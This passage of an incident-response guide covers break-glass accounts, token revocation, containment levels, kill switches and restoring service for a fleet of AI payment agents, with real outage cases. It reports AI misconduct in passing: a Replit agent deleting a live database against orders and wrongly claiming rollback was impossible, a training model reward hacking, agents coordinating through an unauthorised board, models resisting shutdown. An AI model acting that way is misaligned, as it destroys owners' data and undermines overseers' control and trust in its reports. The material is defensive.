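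Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts. They should exist only in its cloud service, so that an outage in the customer's own login system doesn't disable them. They should also use a different sign-in method from the everyday administrator accounts, such as a physical security key if administrators normally approve logins on a phone app. The key must not expire, and the accounts must be exempt from automatic clean-up of unused accounts. Administrators should also exempt them from policies that restrict logins, since a rule that only approved laptops may connect could lock out the person trying to fix the problem.

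The credentials belong in fireproof safes in separate places. The safes also protect the credentials from AI agents, which can search every file they have permission to read but cannot open a safe.

One dishonest employee with such a key could do enormous damage. A company can reduce that risk with two-person release, in which nobody can use the account alone. For example, one person might know the safe's combination and another the PIN of the security key inside it. Microsoft's guidance does not call for two-person release, which makes the account harder to use in a hurry. If each person answers the phone 90% of the time, the company can reach both only 81% of the time. If two people know the combination and two others know the PIN, it can reach at least one of each about 98% of the time. These figures assume that people are unavailable for unrelated reasons, so they would not hold if the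 mobile network were down.

Every use of the emergency account should set off an alarm that reaches other administrators. Email may fail along with the login service, so the company should have a second way to deliver the alarm. Microsoft recommends a review after each use to establish whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and whether the person did only what the situation required.

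Microsoft also tells customers to test the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever the relevant staff change. Staff should log in, carry out an administrative task and confirm that the alarm goes off. An organisation that skips these tests may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired or the accounts no longer work, according to Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*.

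In American healthcare, emergency access is a legal requirement, because a patient may be harmed if a doctor cannot see a list of allergies. The federal rule in eCFR's *Technical safeguards* requires organisations that handle patients' electronic records to have a procedure for obtaining necessary records during an emergency, but leaves the details to them. It also requires a unique name or number for every user and a way to record and examine activity. A shared break-glass account makes this harder, because the log would show which account was used but not who used it. Microsoft offers individual emergency accounts as an alternative. These make people more accountable and let them work from other locations, but more people then hold powerful credentials.

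For the invoice company, the main drawback of a safe is the time it takes to open. If the engineer needs 20 minutes to find two colleagues and get the key out, the agents can send another £1.2 million. The automatic trip and the telephone call to the bank should therefore work without the break-glass account. The engineer can use that account afterwards to revoke tokens and repair the login service. The safe could also hold the staff's separate login for the bank and a printed runbook.

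### Cloudflare's wider emergency routes

Cloudflare had break-glass procedures when its network failed in November and December 2025, but they did not help enough. The company secures its own systems with its own products, so an outage can leave staff without the tools they need to end it. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), security systems kept staff out of tools they needed in both incidents, and some internal systems had also failed.

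Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem in November. The login page for their control panel used a Cloudflare service that checks whether a visitor is human, and that service was down. Customers who were already logged in, or whose software held a service token, could still change their settings. Everyone else was locked out when they might have wanted to route traffic around Cloudflare.

Until then, only a handful of Cloudflare's staff could use its emergency routes, which reached few tools. Cloudflare has since identified the tools people need to see what is happening, find faults and make changes, and has built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services. More than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026.

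This looks like an improvement, though Cloudflare gives no timings from the drill to show how much faster staff now get in. But each backup route also gives intruders another way in, and widening the group who can use it creates more credentials to steal. The alarms and reviews that Microsoft recommends become more important as the group grows.

### Why a disabled agent can keep paying

If the engineer gets in and disables all 200 agents in the company's login service, the agents can no longer get new access tokens, but they may still be able to use the ones they have.

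Software services often check an access token by confirming that it is genuine and has not expired. This check is fast and works even when the login service is down. But NHIMG, which publishes guidance on the identities of software and AI agents, points out that a service that cannot find out about revocations will accept a revoked token until it expires.

Okta, which sells login services, says that using the kill switch in its product for AI agents requires an administrator to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire unless the administrator explicitly revokes them. Okta plans to add automatic triggering, but for now it tells customers who need a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a manual runbook.

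The labels on these controls can be misleading. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* describes a product in which an administrator can permanently "revoke" an agent, but the agent's existing tokens still work until they expire. An engineer who sees "revoked" could easily assume that the agent has lost its access, much as the operators at Three Mile Island assumed from their light that the valve had closed.

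The company can estimate how much this might cost by assuming that the bank's payment service checks only expiry, that the engineer disabled each agent just after it received a new token, and that the agents' software is still running. At £60,000 a minute, the agents can send another £3.6 million if tokens last 60 minutes, or £300,000 if they last five. In practice the agents would have received their tokens at different times, so the average token would be halfway through its life and both figures would halve.

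A thief with a copied token could do more damage, because the thief could make payments faster than the agents do. The company should therefore ask the bank to limit how much anyone can pay with a single token.

An access token that expires after five minutes offers much less protection if the agent can renew it. Many services also issue a refresh token, which software exchanges for new access tokens. SecureAuth's *The New JML Gap* describes an agent that stores a refresh token from an outside service and renews its access directly with that service. If the employer dismisses the agent's owner and disables their account, the agent keeps its access because the renewals never pass through the employer's login service. SecureAuth, which sells identity software, says that refresh tokens routinely last 90 days or more.

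Other keys can last indefinitely. According to Okta's *How an API Token is expired and get deactivated*, the API tokens that let software send commands to Okta expire 30 days after they are created or last used, so a token used every day does not expire. These tokens stop working as soon as an administrator deactivates the user account they belong to, so responders don't need to cancel them separately. Different kinds of credentials can behave differently even within one company's products, so the runbook should include instructions for cancelling each kind.

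### Shared, delegated and forgotten credentials

Revoking a credential cuts off every system that uses it. If all 200 invoice agents share one key, the engineer cannot cut off a single suspect agent without stopping the other 199. If the payroll software uses the same key, revoking it stops wage payments too. A shared key also makes it harder to judge what caused the incident, because the bank's log cannot show which agent made a payment.

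Organisations commonly run AI agents under shared accounts or a person's login. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which the security company Aembit commissioned. It found that 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. The second arrangement is particularly awkward in an emergency. If an agent uses an accounts clerk's login, disabling that login also locks out the clerk, who may be the person best able to sort out the invoices. The survey also found that 68% of organisations could not accurately tell agents' activity from people's.

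Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies recommends giving each agent a separate identity with its own keys, and keeping a register of approved agents. Services should refuse any agent or key not on the register. Separate identities let an engineer revoke one agent's access while the rest keep paying invoices, or replace a stolen key and let a cleared agent continue.

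Permissions also need to be separated. While the cause is unknown, the engineer may want to remove only the agents' permission to pay new accounts. If the bank reads all of an agent's permissions from one token, the engineer cannot remove just one permission before the token expires. The company could instead issue one token for paying established suppliers and another for paying new ones.

Agents can also pass on their access. An invoice agent might start a helper to look up a supplier's address and give it a token for the supplier database. If the engineer then disables the invoice agent, the helper may keep working. Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) reports that 97% of the technology leaders it surveyed run agents that call other agents, and 40% connect to other organisations' agents. The six agencies want every delegation to have an expiry time and be recorded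 in a chain of grants. Responders can then follow the chain from the suspect agent to every helper and revoke those tokens too.

An agent with enough permission could create a new user account or key for itself. The agencies would forbid agents to change their own privileges, but a responder should not assume that the rule worked. Listing every credential created since the incident began, and asking a person to vouch for each one, may reveal access that nobody knew about.

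Some keys are left in configuration files, old logs or messages to colleagues. An agent or intruder that finds one can use it without taking over the identity it belongs to, and disabling the agent does not stop the key from working. Regularly replacing keys, which engineers call rotation, makes old copies useless. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), the original report of the Aembit survey, found that a third of organisations did not know how often they rotated their agents' credentials, and 9% said they did so rarely or never.

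### How long a token should last

Short-lived tokens limit what a disabled agent can do, but they make the agents depend more on the login service. Cutting the token lifetime from 60 minutes to five increases the 200 invoice agents' access renewals from 200 to 2,400 an hour, and if the login service fails, every agent loses access within five minutes.

Suppose the login service is down for ten minutes. With five-minute tokens, the average agent loses access after two and a half minutes and stays locked out for the remaining seven and a half, so the outage delays 300 payments. With 60-minute tokens, only a sixth of the agents lose access, for an average of five minutes, and the outage delays about 33. If each delayed payment costs £5, the shorter tokens cost the company about £1,330 more per outage.

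In an incident where every payment is bad and the bank checks only expiry, the shorter tokens cut the average loss from £1.8 million to £150,000, a saving of £1.65 million. The longer tokens would be cheaper only if the company had more than 1,200 login outages for each such incident, or about 60 if only 5% of payments were bad. Short tokens are clearly better for invoices, but they would be a worse choice for an agent that helps to dispatch ambulances.

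There are also ways to make the bank's check less crude.

| What the payment service checks | Most the agents can send after losing access | If the login service fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry only, 60-minute tokens | £3.6 million | Agents stop one by one over an hour |
| Expiry only, five-minute tokens | £300,000 | All agents stop within five minutes |
| Expiry, plus a list of revoked tokens updated every ten seconds | £10,000 | Agents stop as their tokens expire, and the list goes out of date |
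| The login service's approval for each payment | Almost nothing | All agents stop at once |

The list of revoked tokens seems to be the best compromise for the invoice company, if the bank will support it. It works only if the engineer both disables the agents and revokes the tokens. NHIMG, which recommends such lists, warns that they work less well when an agent uses many disconnected services, because the agent may reach a service before notice of the revocation does.

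The six agencies favour a design closer to the last row, with a central check of identity and permission for every request. They warn against services that check an agent's permissions only when it starts up, since an attacker can exploit a permission that the company has already withdrawn. Checking every request centrally is the safest design against a rogue agent, but it makes the central check a single point of failure. If the bank will not change its system, the company can run the check on its own gateway between the agents and the bank, provided that the agents have no other route to the bank.

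When Cloudflare's login page broke in November 2025, customers who still had a valid session or token were better off because they did not need to log in. An engineer's emergency session should therefore last long enough to finish the job, even though an agent's token should last only minutes.

These times may be difficult to set separately. Okta does not allow agents' tokens to last less than five minutes, and it warns that changing the lifetime affects every program that uses the same authorisation server. The invoice agents should therefore have their own authorisation server. Disabling that server is one of the three steps in Okta's kill switch, and the engineer will hesitate less if nothing else depends on it.

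### How quickly companies can revoke access

Survey results vary widely on how fast organisations can cut off an agent. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, found that only 6% of 900 senior technology leaders in the US and UK could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives in six countries, found that 26% could do it within minutes.

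The respondents' different jobs and countries seem unlikely to explain the gap. Respondents may also have understood the question differently, with some thinking of disabling an agent's record, which takes moments, and others of finding and cancelling all its credentials, which could take days. Both sponsors sell a remedy for slow revocation, and both surveys rely on what people said they could do. Even on Okta's more encouraging figure, most organisations could not cut off an agent within minutes. They may well need to, as 58% of Gravitee's respondents had already revoked an agent's access during a live incident.

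The training organisation SANS suggests that security teams ask how long it would take to replace every credential, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper". The invoice company could start with one test agent that can pay only £1 at a time to the company's own account. The engineer disables the agent, revokes its tokens and has it keep trying to pay until the bank refuses. If the refusal comes after four minutes, the same delay for all 200 agents could cost £240,000.

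## Containing the system and checking that it has stopped

Even if the bank refuses a revoked token within seconds, the agent that held it may still be running. It could edit the company's files, start a helper or find another key. Revoking a token removes only one kind of access, so the engineer needs other ways to stop an agent, some narrower in scope and some much wider.

### From one request to the whole cluster

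Suppose the invoice agents' harness runs on a cluster, a group of the company's own computers that share work, and the AI model runs on a supplier's servers. The engineer could step in at any of seven levels. A session here is one continuous run of work, such as a batch of invoices.

| Level | What it halts | What it misses | What else it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | A single payment | The agent's next payment, about five minutes later | Almost nothing |
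| One session | The agent's current batch | A new session that reads the same saved notes | The rest of the batch |
| One agent | All of that agent's work | Helpers it has started, and other agents with the same fault | One payment in 200 |
| A class of agents | Every agent with the same job or software version | Agents outside the class that hold the same tokens | All automatic payments, if the class is the invoice agents |
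| Outbound network access | Anything the agents send outside the company's environment | Changes to internal databases, and copied tokens in use elsewhere | Other programs that share the connection |
| The link to the model's servers | New decisions by the agents | Scripts the agents have already started | Other software that uses the link |
| The whole cluster | Every program on those computers | Copies on other computers, and instructions the bank already holds | Everything else the cluster runs, perhaps including payroll |

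The right systems to stop are all those that share the suspected fault, which may belong to different departments. If last night's update is the suspected cause, they include any purchasing agents that also received it.

Cutting the link to the model works because the agent's harness gets its decisions from the model's replies. Without those replies, it has no new decisions to carry out. But a script that the agent wrote earlier is ordinary software and can still run without the model.

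The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends having several of these levels ready. It published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI systems acted without approval. In July, for example, researchers on a government-backed assessment found 19 instances of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine. The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may require more than stopping the AI process, so the centre also wants controls that quickly restrict network access and disconnect the agents from the model's servers.

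Those controls are easier to use if the company has kept the system's parts separate. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises running the agents, their supporting systems and the model apart from one another where possible. It also advises that networks allow only connections on an approved list. An engineer can then contain an agent by deleting entries from the list, without having to identify every destination it might connect to.

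The NCSC grades network restrictions on a four-level scale, starting with unrestricted access. At the strictest level, there is no outside access and the model runs on the organisation's own machines. A company at the strict end has fewer connections to cut in an emergency. However, closing the outside connection would not stop its agents from reaching the model, so it needs a separate way to cut the internal link.

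Different people may control each level. Feldgoise and colleagues call them "intervention owners" and note that they need not have developed the technology or own it. At the invoice company, the duty engineer might control the harness and the network team might control the outbound connection, while the model supplier could close its own end of that connection. In May, the NCSC advised organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

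Cutting the electricity to a data centre has a wider scope than any level in the table, but it may not work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) calls cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

### The order of work

Stopping more than one request or session usually requires several of these levels, and the order matters. A reasonable sequence for the invoice agents has seven steps.

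1. **Block new launches.** Clusters often replace a program that stops, so agents that the engineer shuts down could be back within seconds.
2. **Cut outbound access.** One change to the network stops all 200 agents from reaching the bank, even if one of them holds a key that nobody knows about.
3. **Revoke credentials.** A thief with a copied token does not need the agents' connection.
4. **Isolate the agents internally.** Until then they can still reach databases, shared folders and one another.
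5. **Preserve evidence.**
6. **Terminate the agents.**
7. **Clear what they left elsewhere.** This may include scheduled jobs, new accounts and helpers on other services.

The sequence puts the steps that are easiest to undo near the start, when the engineer knows least. If the agents turn out to have been working properly, the engineer can reopen the network in a minute and issue new tokens soon afterwards, but nobody can recover the contents of a terminated program's memory. This order fits the six cyber security agencies' guidance of May 2026. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that, until methods for securing agents mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency.

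The order of these steps can change with the circumstances. If every payment is going to a thief, spending two minutes blocking launches before cutting the connection costs £120,000. In that case, the engineer should cut the connection first, since any replacement agents would be unable to use it.

If the engineer suspects an intruder, there is reason to move quickly through steps 2 to 4, or to prepare them and carry them out together, because an intruder who sees one stolen token fail may switch to another or start deleting files. If the engineer suspects only a bad update, there is no intruder to react, and a more gradual approach is safer for the rest of the network.

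If the agents' logs go to a separate store outside the cluster, cutting all outbound access can stop new entries from reaching it, so the engineer should leave that one route open. The store should accept new entries from the agents but not let them read or change old ones.

Isolating agents from one another matters because they may cooperate in ways nobody planned. Homeland Security News Wire reports that OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, traded messages and files through an unauthorised message board before the attack on Hugging Face. If the engineer stops suspect agents one at a time, those still running may pick up the others' work, whether or not they are trying to avoid a shutdown.

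Clearing up is the easiest step to neglect because the emergency seems to be over. Suppose a thief tricked one agent into saving a note saying that a supplier had moved to a new bank account. The engineer terminates all 200 agents, but the note stays in a shared folder. When the company starts fresh agents, they read the note and pay the thief again. Staff therefore need to list everything the agents have created or changed since the incident began, and freeze any queued tasks until somebody has reviewed them.

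### Whether to preserve a running machine

Step 5 requires the engineer to choose between switching the computer off and leaving it running. Switching it off destroys anything held only in memory, which may include open network connections, keys in use and programs that never wrote a file to disk. Leaving it running gives a faulty agent or an intruder more time to cause harm or overwrite the evidence the engineer is trying to save.

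The choice is easier for a virtual machine, which is a computer that software simulates on a larger one. An engineer can usually pause it, which freezes its programs with their memory intact and keeps the agent from acting while staff decide what to keep. The engineer can then copy the memory and disk before destroying the machine. The copies contain live keys and suppliers' bank details, so the company must guard them, and investigators should never start a copy with a network connection.

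Much of the evidence about what an AI agent did lies outside the machine it ran on. Its actions depended on its instructions, the version of the model and all the text it had read so far. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for a record of these, because it may act differently the second time. The NCSC wants organisations to keep agents' transcripts alongside access logs and records of network traffic, if possible in a form that nobody can alter. The model's supplier may also hold some of these records and may delete them on a schedule, so the runbook should include a request to keep them.

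Good records make it easier to shut down a machine quickly. If the transcript and network traffic are already stored elsewhere, the company loses little evidence by shutting the machine down immediately. If the engineer has no such records but has isolated the machine, it makes sense to take ten minutes to copy it first. If nobody can isolate the machine and money is still being lost, the engineer should shut it down immediately and accept the loss of evidence.

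Copying all 200 agents could take hours. If ten are faulty and the engineer copies ten at random, the chance of including at least one faulty agent is about 41%. It is better to start with the agents whose payments went to unfamiliar accounts and add two or three apparently normal ones for comparison. The engineer can trace payments to particular agents only if each agent has its own identity at the bank.

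### AWS switches off its own automation

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault in an automatic system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, took down the Northern Virginia region's DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on. AWS's engineers had to repair it by hand.

DynamoDB used two kinds of program to keep its DNS addresses up to date. A "planner" regularly drew up a list of the servers that should receive traffic, and three independent "enactors" published the lists. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one enactor was running unusually late and replaced a new plan with a much older one. It had checked that its plan was current, but only before it started. A second enactor then deleted the old plan because it was out of date, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The deletion also left the enactors unable to apply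 another plan.

AWS had designed the automation to recover from many kinds of problems, and had run three enactors so that one could fail safely. But this problem came from an interaction between two of them, and the third could not fix it.

The outage began at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS fault within 50 minutes, but some of their tools relied on DynamoDB and needed a temporary fix first. They restored the addresses by 2.25 a.m. AWS then disabled the planner and enactors worldwide until it could correct the defect, although only one region had failed. In the terms of the table above, AWS stopped a whole class, which was sensible if other regions had the same defect.

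The disruption continued after the addresses were repaired. A system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4.14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, and the system recovered by 5.28.

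Fixing the next problem required switching something off. AWS's load balancers spread traffic across servers, and an automatic health check removes any part that appears to have failed. That morning, new servers came into service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment sometimes failed the check and was repeatedly removed and put back. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered another automatic response, called failover, that removed even more capacity.

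AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6.52 a.m. At 9.36 a.m. engineers disabled automatic failover, which brought all the available healthy equipment back into service and ended the connection errors. They re-enabled it at 2.09 p.m., once servers were launching normally again.

The engineers left the load balancers running and stopped only the failover function, which was doing the harm. As a result, failover would not have responded to a real failure for four and a half hours. The engineers took two hours and 44 minutes from detection to stop it, and a runbook page on suspending failover might have shortened that time. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove, so that a mistaken health check does less damage before anyone intervenes.

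### Why a quiet dashboard proves little

After terminating the invoice agents, the engineer sees no activity on the dashboard. The agents may have stopped, the program that reports their activity may have stopped instead, or one agent may still be running but between payments.

The last possibility is easy to underestimate. If a lone survivor's payments come at random intervals, averaging one every five minutes, the chance that it pays nothing for t minutes is e^(−t/5). An engineer who watched for one minute would miss it 82% of the time, and would have to watch for 15 minutes to reduce that to 5%. If ten agents had survived, a minute and a half would be enough. So although a minute without payments at the bank is good evidence that a block on all 200 agents is working, it is only weak evidence that every agent has gone.

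A lack of new entries also doesn't show that the system has stopped if the source is slow or broken. The engineer can check this by sending £1 from the staff's separate bank login and timing how long it takes to appear on the bank's list. If it takes four minutes, the list cannot yet show transactions from the last four minutes.

No single record can confirm the whole stop, so the engineer should consult several that the agents cannot edit.

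| What to confirm | Where to look | What this may miss |
|---|---|---|
| No agent is running | The cluster's own list of programs | Copies on other computers |
| No agent is using the model | The supplier's record of the company's usage | An agent using somebody else's key or another model |
| No agent is sending traffic | The log of the firewall, which controls connections to the outside | Traffic inside the company |
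| No payment is leaving | The bank's list | Payments scheduled for later |

The firewall log is useful even when the block works because it shows whether anything is still trying to connect, which the bank's list would not. Repeated refused connections mean that the agents cannot get out, but also that the engineer has more to terminate.

A source can return wrong information as well as fail to respond. During the AWS outage, the company's support site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours. AWS had designed the site to bypass an internal account system if that system failed to respond, but the system returned invalid information instead. If two of the engineer's sources conflict, the safe assumption is that an agent is still running.

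People outside the company may be the first to notice an agent that is still running after a shutdown. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents easy for others to identify, for instance by adding identifying information to what the agents send. A supplier's security team that sees strange requests would then know whom to call. An intruder would leave this information out, so its absence doesn't show that a request is safe.

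An agent's statement that it has stopped is weak evidence that it has. In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, and even an honest agent would not know about a copy of itself on another machine.

### The case against kill switches

In *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) considers a full shutdown too blunt and would instead revoke an agent's access to one system. Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the same month that no single switch would fix every problem, partly because some AI systems run on computers outside US control. But she expected emergency overrides at different layers to help with some problems, according to NDTV.

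In a paper published through CSET that November, Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broad stops cause disruption, but they do not argue against kill switches. They say that different incidents need different measures. Blocking an internet address or an account might stop somebody who is misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, and they accept that the extra disruption may then be justified.

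Whether to stop every agent or only the suspected ones depends largely on how fast losses are mounting. Suppose 5% of the company's payments are going astray, at a cost of £3,000 a minute, and the engineer suspects one small group of agents. Stopping only that group costs almost nothing, but there is a one-in-five chance that it is the wrong group, and finding out takes two minutes. Stopping all 200 agents for half an hour would delay payments at a cost of £6,000. Trying the narrow stop first therefore risks an average of 0.2 × 2 × £3,000, or £1,200, and saves an average of 0.8 × £6,000, or £4,800. The narrow stop is the better first move until losses reach £12,000 a minute, when a fifth of all payments are going astray. Above that rate, the engineer should stop all the agents and then look for the faulty group.

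The complaint that kill switches are pressed too late is harder to answer. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga argued, about CrowdStrike's product, that somebody first has to know which agent to stop. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, warned after the summer's incidents that detecting a problem after the fact would not be enough. A switch cannot recover money that has already gone, but if the engineer presses it ten minutes late while every payment is going to a thief, it still saves £60,000 for each further minute the agents would have run.

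Because the switch is used late, it makes sense to put other controls before it. The invoice company limits payments to new accounts and how much one token can spend, and these limits work before anyone suspects a fault. Once someone does, the engineer can stop one agent or a class of agents, and use the full shutdown only if those measures fail or the damage is happening too fast to try them first. A company with only a full shutdown would probably hesitate to use it, because stopping one bad agent would mean suspending every payment.

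George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, compares his company's kill switch to an airbag. The comparison is fair, because such a product should supplement other safeguards, as an airbag supplements brakes. CrowdStrike also makes the larger claim that the switch puts people in control. The features Cybernews lists, which come from CrowdStrike's press release, include cutting an agent's access to the enterprise network. However, an agent that had copied itself to a rented server outside that network would presumably keep running.

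## Restoring service and deciding when to restart

Invoices keep arriving at 2,400 an hour after the engineer has confirmed that no agent is running. The arrangements the company made before the incident largely determine how soon it can start paying them again and which records it can use.

### Limits on lost time and lost data

Organisations that plan for disasters set two limits for each service. The recovery time objective is the longest outage they accept. The recovery point objective is the largest loss of recent data they accept, measured in time. The invoice company might accept an outage of eight hours, because few suppliers mind being paid later the same day, and the loss of one hour's data.

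To meet the second objective, the company must back up its payment records at least every hour. If a disk fails at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, the company loses the records of at most 2,400 payments, which staff can re-enter from the bank's list. Backups every five minutes would reduce the maximum loss to 200 payments. A live mirror, a second copy that repeats every change as it happens, would reduce the loss almost to zero.

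Restoring from a mirror or the latest backup assumes that the newest copy is the best one. That is true when a disk breaks, but if the agents have been writing false entries, the mirror copies them within seconds and the latest backup contains them too.

### How the cause moves the restore point

Suppose that on the same Wednesday morning, responders find that the agents have been recording payments against the wrong invoices since 2 p.m. on Monday. The last good backup is now 44 hours old. The agents have made 105,600 payments since then, worth £158.4 million, and staff have to check each one or replay it into the restored records.

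Clerks would need 5,280 hours to check every payment at three minutes each. A program can match most of the payments on the bank's list to approved invoices. If it matches 99% of them, ten clerks can check the remaining 1,056 in a little over five hours.

| What responders believe | What to restore | What to check or replay |
|---|---|---|
| A disk failed at 10 a.m. on Wednesday | The latest hourly backup | Up to 2,400 payments |
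| The agents have corrupted the records since 2 p.m. on Monday | The last backup before then | 105,600 payments |
| A thief altered the supplier database | The supplier details from before the first change | Payments to every supplier whose details changed |
| They do not know yet | Nothing on the live system; load several backups elsewhere and compare them | Whatever the comparison throws up |

A company that blames the disk when the agents are at fault will restore Wednesday's backup, see the system start normally and carry on with almost two days of bad records. The opposite mistake leads to a lot of unnecessary checking, but the records end up correct. The older copy is therefore safer if the company must restore a backup before it knows the cause, as long as nobody deletes the newer ones.

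The engineer may know that the agents caused the trouble but not when it began. Suppose the company has a week of backups, one for each of the 168 hours, and needs 20 minutes to load one and compare its newest entries with the bank's list. Checking them all would take 56 hours. If the engineer starts with the middle backup and keeps halving the range, eight checks are enough, which takes two hours and 40 minutes. This method can fail if the fault comes and goes, as Cloudflare's did in November 2025, because the engineer could find a good backup from Tuesday and wrongly rule out a fault on Monday.

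None of this works if the company has already deleted the good copy. If it kept hourly backups for only 24 hours, its oldest copy on Wednesday morning would have been made 20 hours after the corruption began. Some faults stay hidden for much longer. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. According to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months.

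Keeping every hourly backup for a year would be expensive, so companies often keep fewer of them as they age. The invoice company could keep hourly copies for two days, daily copies for a month and weekly copies for a year. If it then discovered a fault that began three months ago, it would still have a clean copy, though it might have to replay up to a week of good payments as well as the bad ones.

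### Backups the agents cannot reach

An agent that can write to the backups can ruin them, whether through a fault or because an intruder controls it. The safest arrangement is for the backup system to log in to the database and collect the data, while nothing on the database's side can log in to the backup store. Some storage also prevents everyone, including administrators, from deleting a file before a set date.

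In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it not to make any more changes without permission. It then reported that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered his data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced that the company would automatically keep live databases separate from development databases.

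If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding data that he could recover with a rollback. An agent could just as easily say that the backups are fine when they aren't. A person can catch either error by trying to restore the data to a separate machine.

### Repairing, rebuilding and working by hand

The company also needs working software to run on the restored data. It can repair the existing machines, or wipe them and rebuild from a clean image, which is a stored copy of the software in a state the company has approved. Repair makes sense when responders know exactly what went wrong and can undo it. If an intruder or a faulty agent had broad access, rebuilding is safer because nobody can be sure of finding every change. The image must be older than the fault, since an image made after a faulty update, for example, would reinstall the problem.

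Repair can take days even when the cause is known and the fix is simple. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that made Windows computers crash on startup. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that were already crashing often could not download the fix. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. On many of them, someone had to start the computer in recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person might also need the computer's 48-digit recovery key.

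A company with 5,000 crashed laptops and 20 technicians, each taking 15 minutes per laptop, would need more than 62 hours of continuous work to repair them all. It would need longer if the recovery keys were on a server that had also crashed. Anyone setting a recovery time objective should therefore count how many machines might need repair in person and how many people can do it.

AI developers sometimes have to choose a restore point for the model itself. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed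 from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made before it had learned these habits. It also changed the training tasks; otherwise the model would probably have learned the same habits again.

The invoice agents' image should include the software, the instructions and the version of the model that the company last approved. It should leave out any notes the agents have saved, since one of those may have caused the incident. The rebuilt agents should get new credentials.

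While the agents are off, clerks can pay the urgent invoices. Suppose 2% of invoices, or 48 an hour, are too urgent to wait, and a clerk takes five minutes to check and pay each one. Four clerks can then keep up. They have to record each payment where the restored system will read it, or the agents will pay the same invoices again.

### When the restart causes the next failure

During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, the off switch worked, but the restart went less well. The fault was in Service Control, which checks requests from customers' software against usage limits and other policies. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that on 29 May Google had added a feature to Service Control that could not handle bad data. About two weeks later, a policy change with blank fields reached that feature and made Service Control crash repeatedly around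 the world.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They had a "red-button" to disable the faulty part ready about 25 minutes after the incident began and had finished deploying it within 40, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata, an affected company, reproduced on its status page. Smaller regions then began to recover.

In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Most regions recovered within two hours, but one of the largest, us-central1, took longer, according to Cyber Security News. The developer site BestHub lists randomised exponential backoff as the missing safeguard. With this method, a program that fails to connect waits a random time before retrying and roughly doubles the range of possible waits after each failure, which spreads out the requests.

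OpenAI had a different kind of restart failure on 4 March 2026. A circuit breaker, a safeguard that suspends an operation when something looks wrong, had paused part of the system that assigns computers to its models. During the pause, other automatic systems kept queuing instructions based on information that was going out of date. When the circuit breaker was released, the queued instructions all ran at once and took many of the machines serving OpenAI's models out of service. Customers had errors and delays for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned the machines by hand. OpenAI (2026) said it would add safeguards to stop queued actions from running in large batches after a long pause.

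Spreading the instructions out would have helped, but they would still have been out of date. The invoice company has the same problem if its agents' payment instructions wait in a queue during a stop. By the time the agents restart, clerks may have paid some of those invoices and suppliers may have withdrawn others. The company should delete the queue and create a new one from the reconciled records.

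It should also expect to catch up slowly. A four-hour stop leaves 9,600 invoices waiting, and the backlog won't shrink at the agents' normal speed because new invoices arrive just as fast. At 50 payments a minute instead of 40, the agents would clear it in 16 hours. But they would then be paying out £75,000 a minute, which might set off the trip for unusual totals. Somebody should raise the trip's limit by a fixed amount for a fixed time and leave the trip switched on.

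### Who signs, and on what evidence

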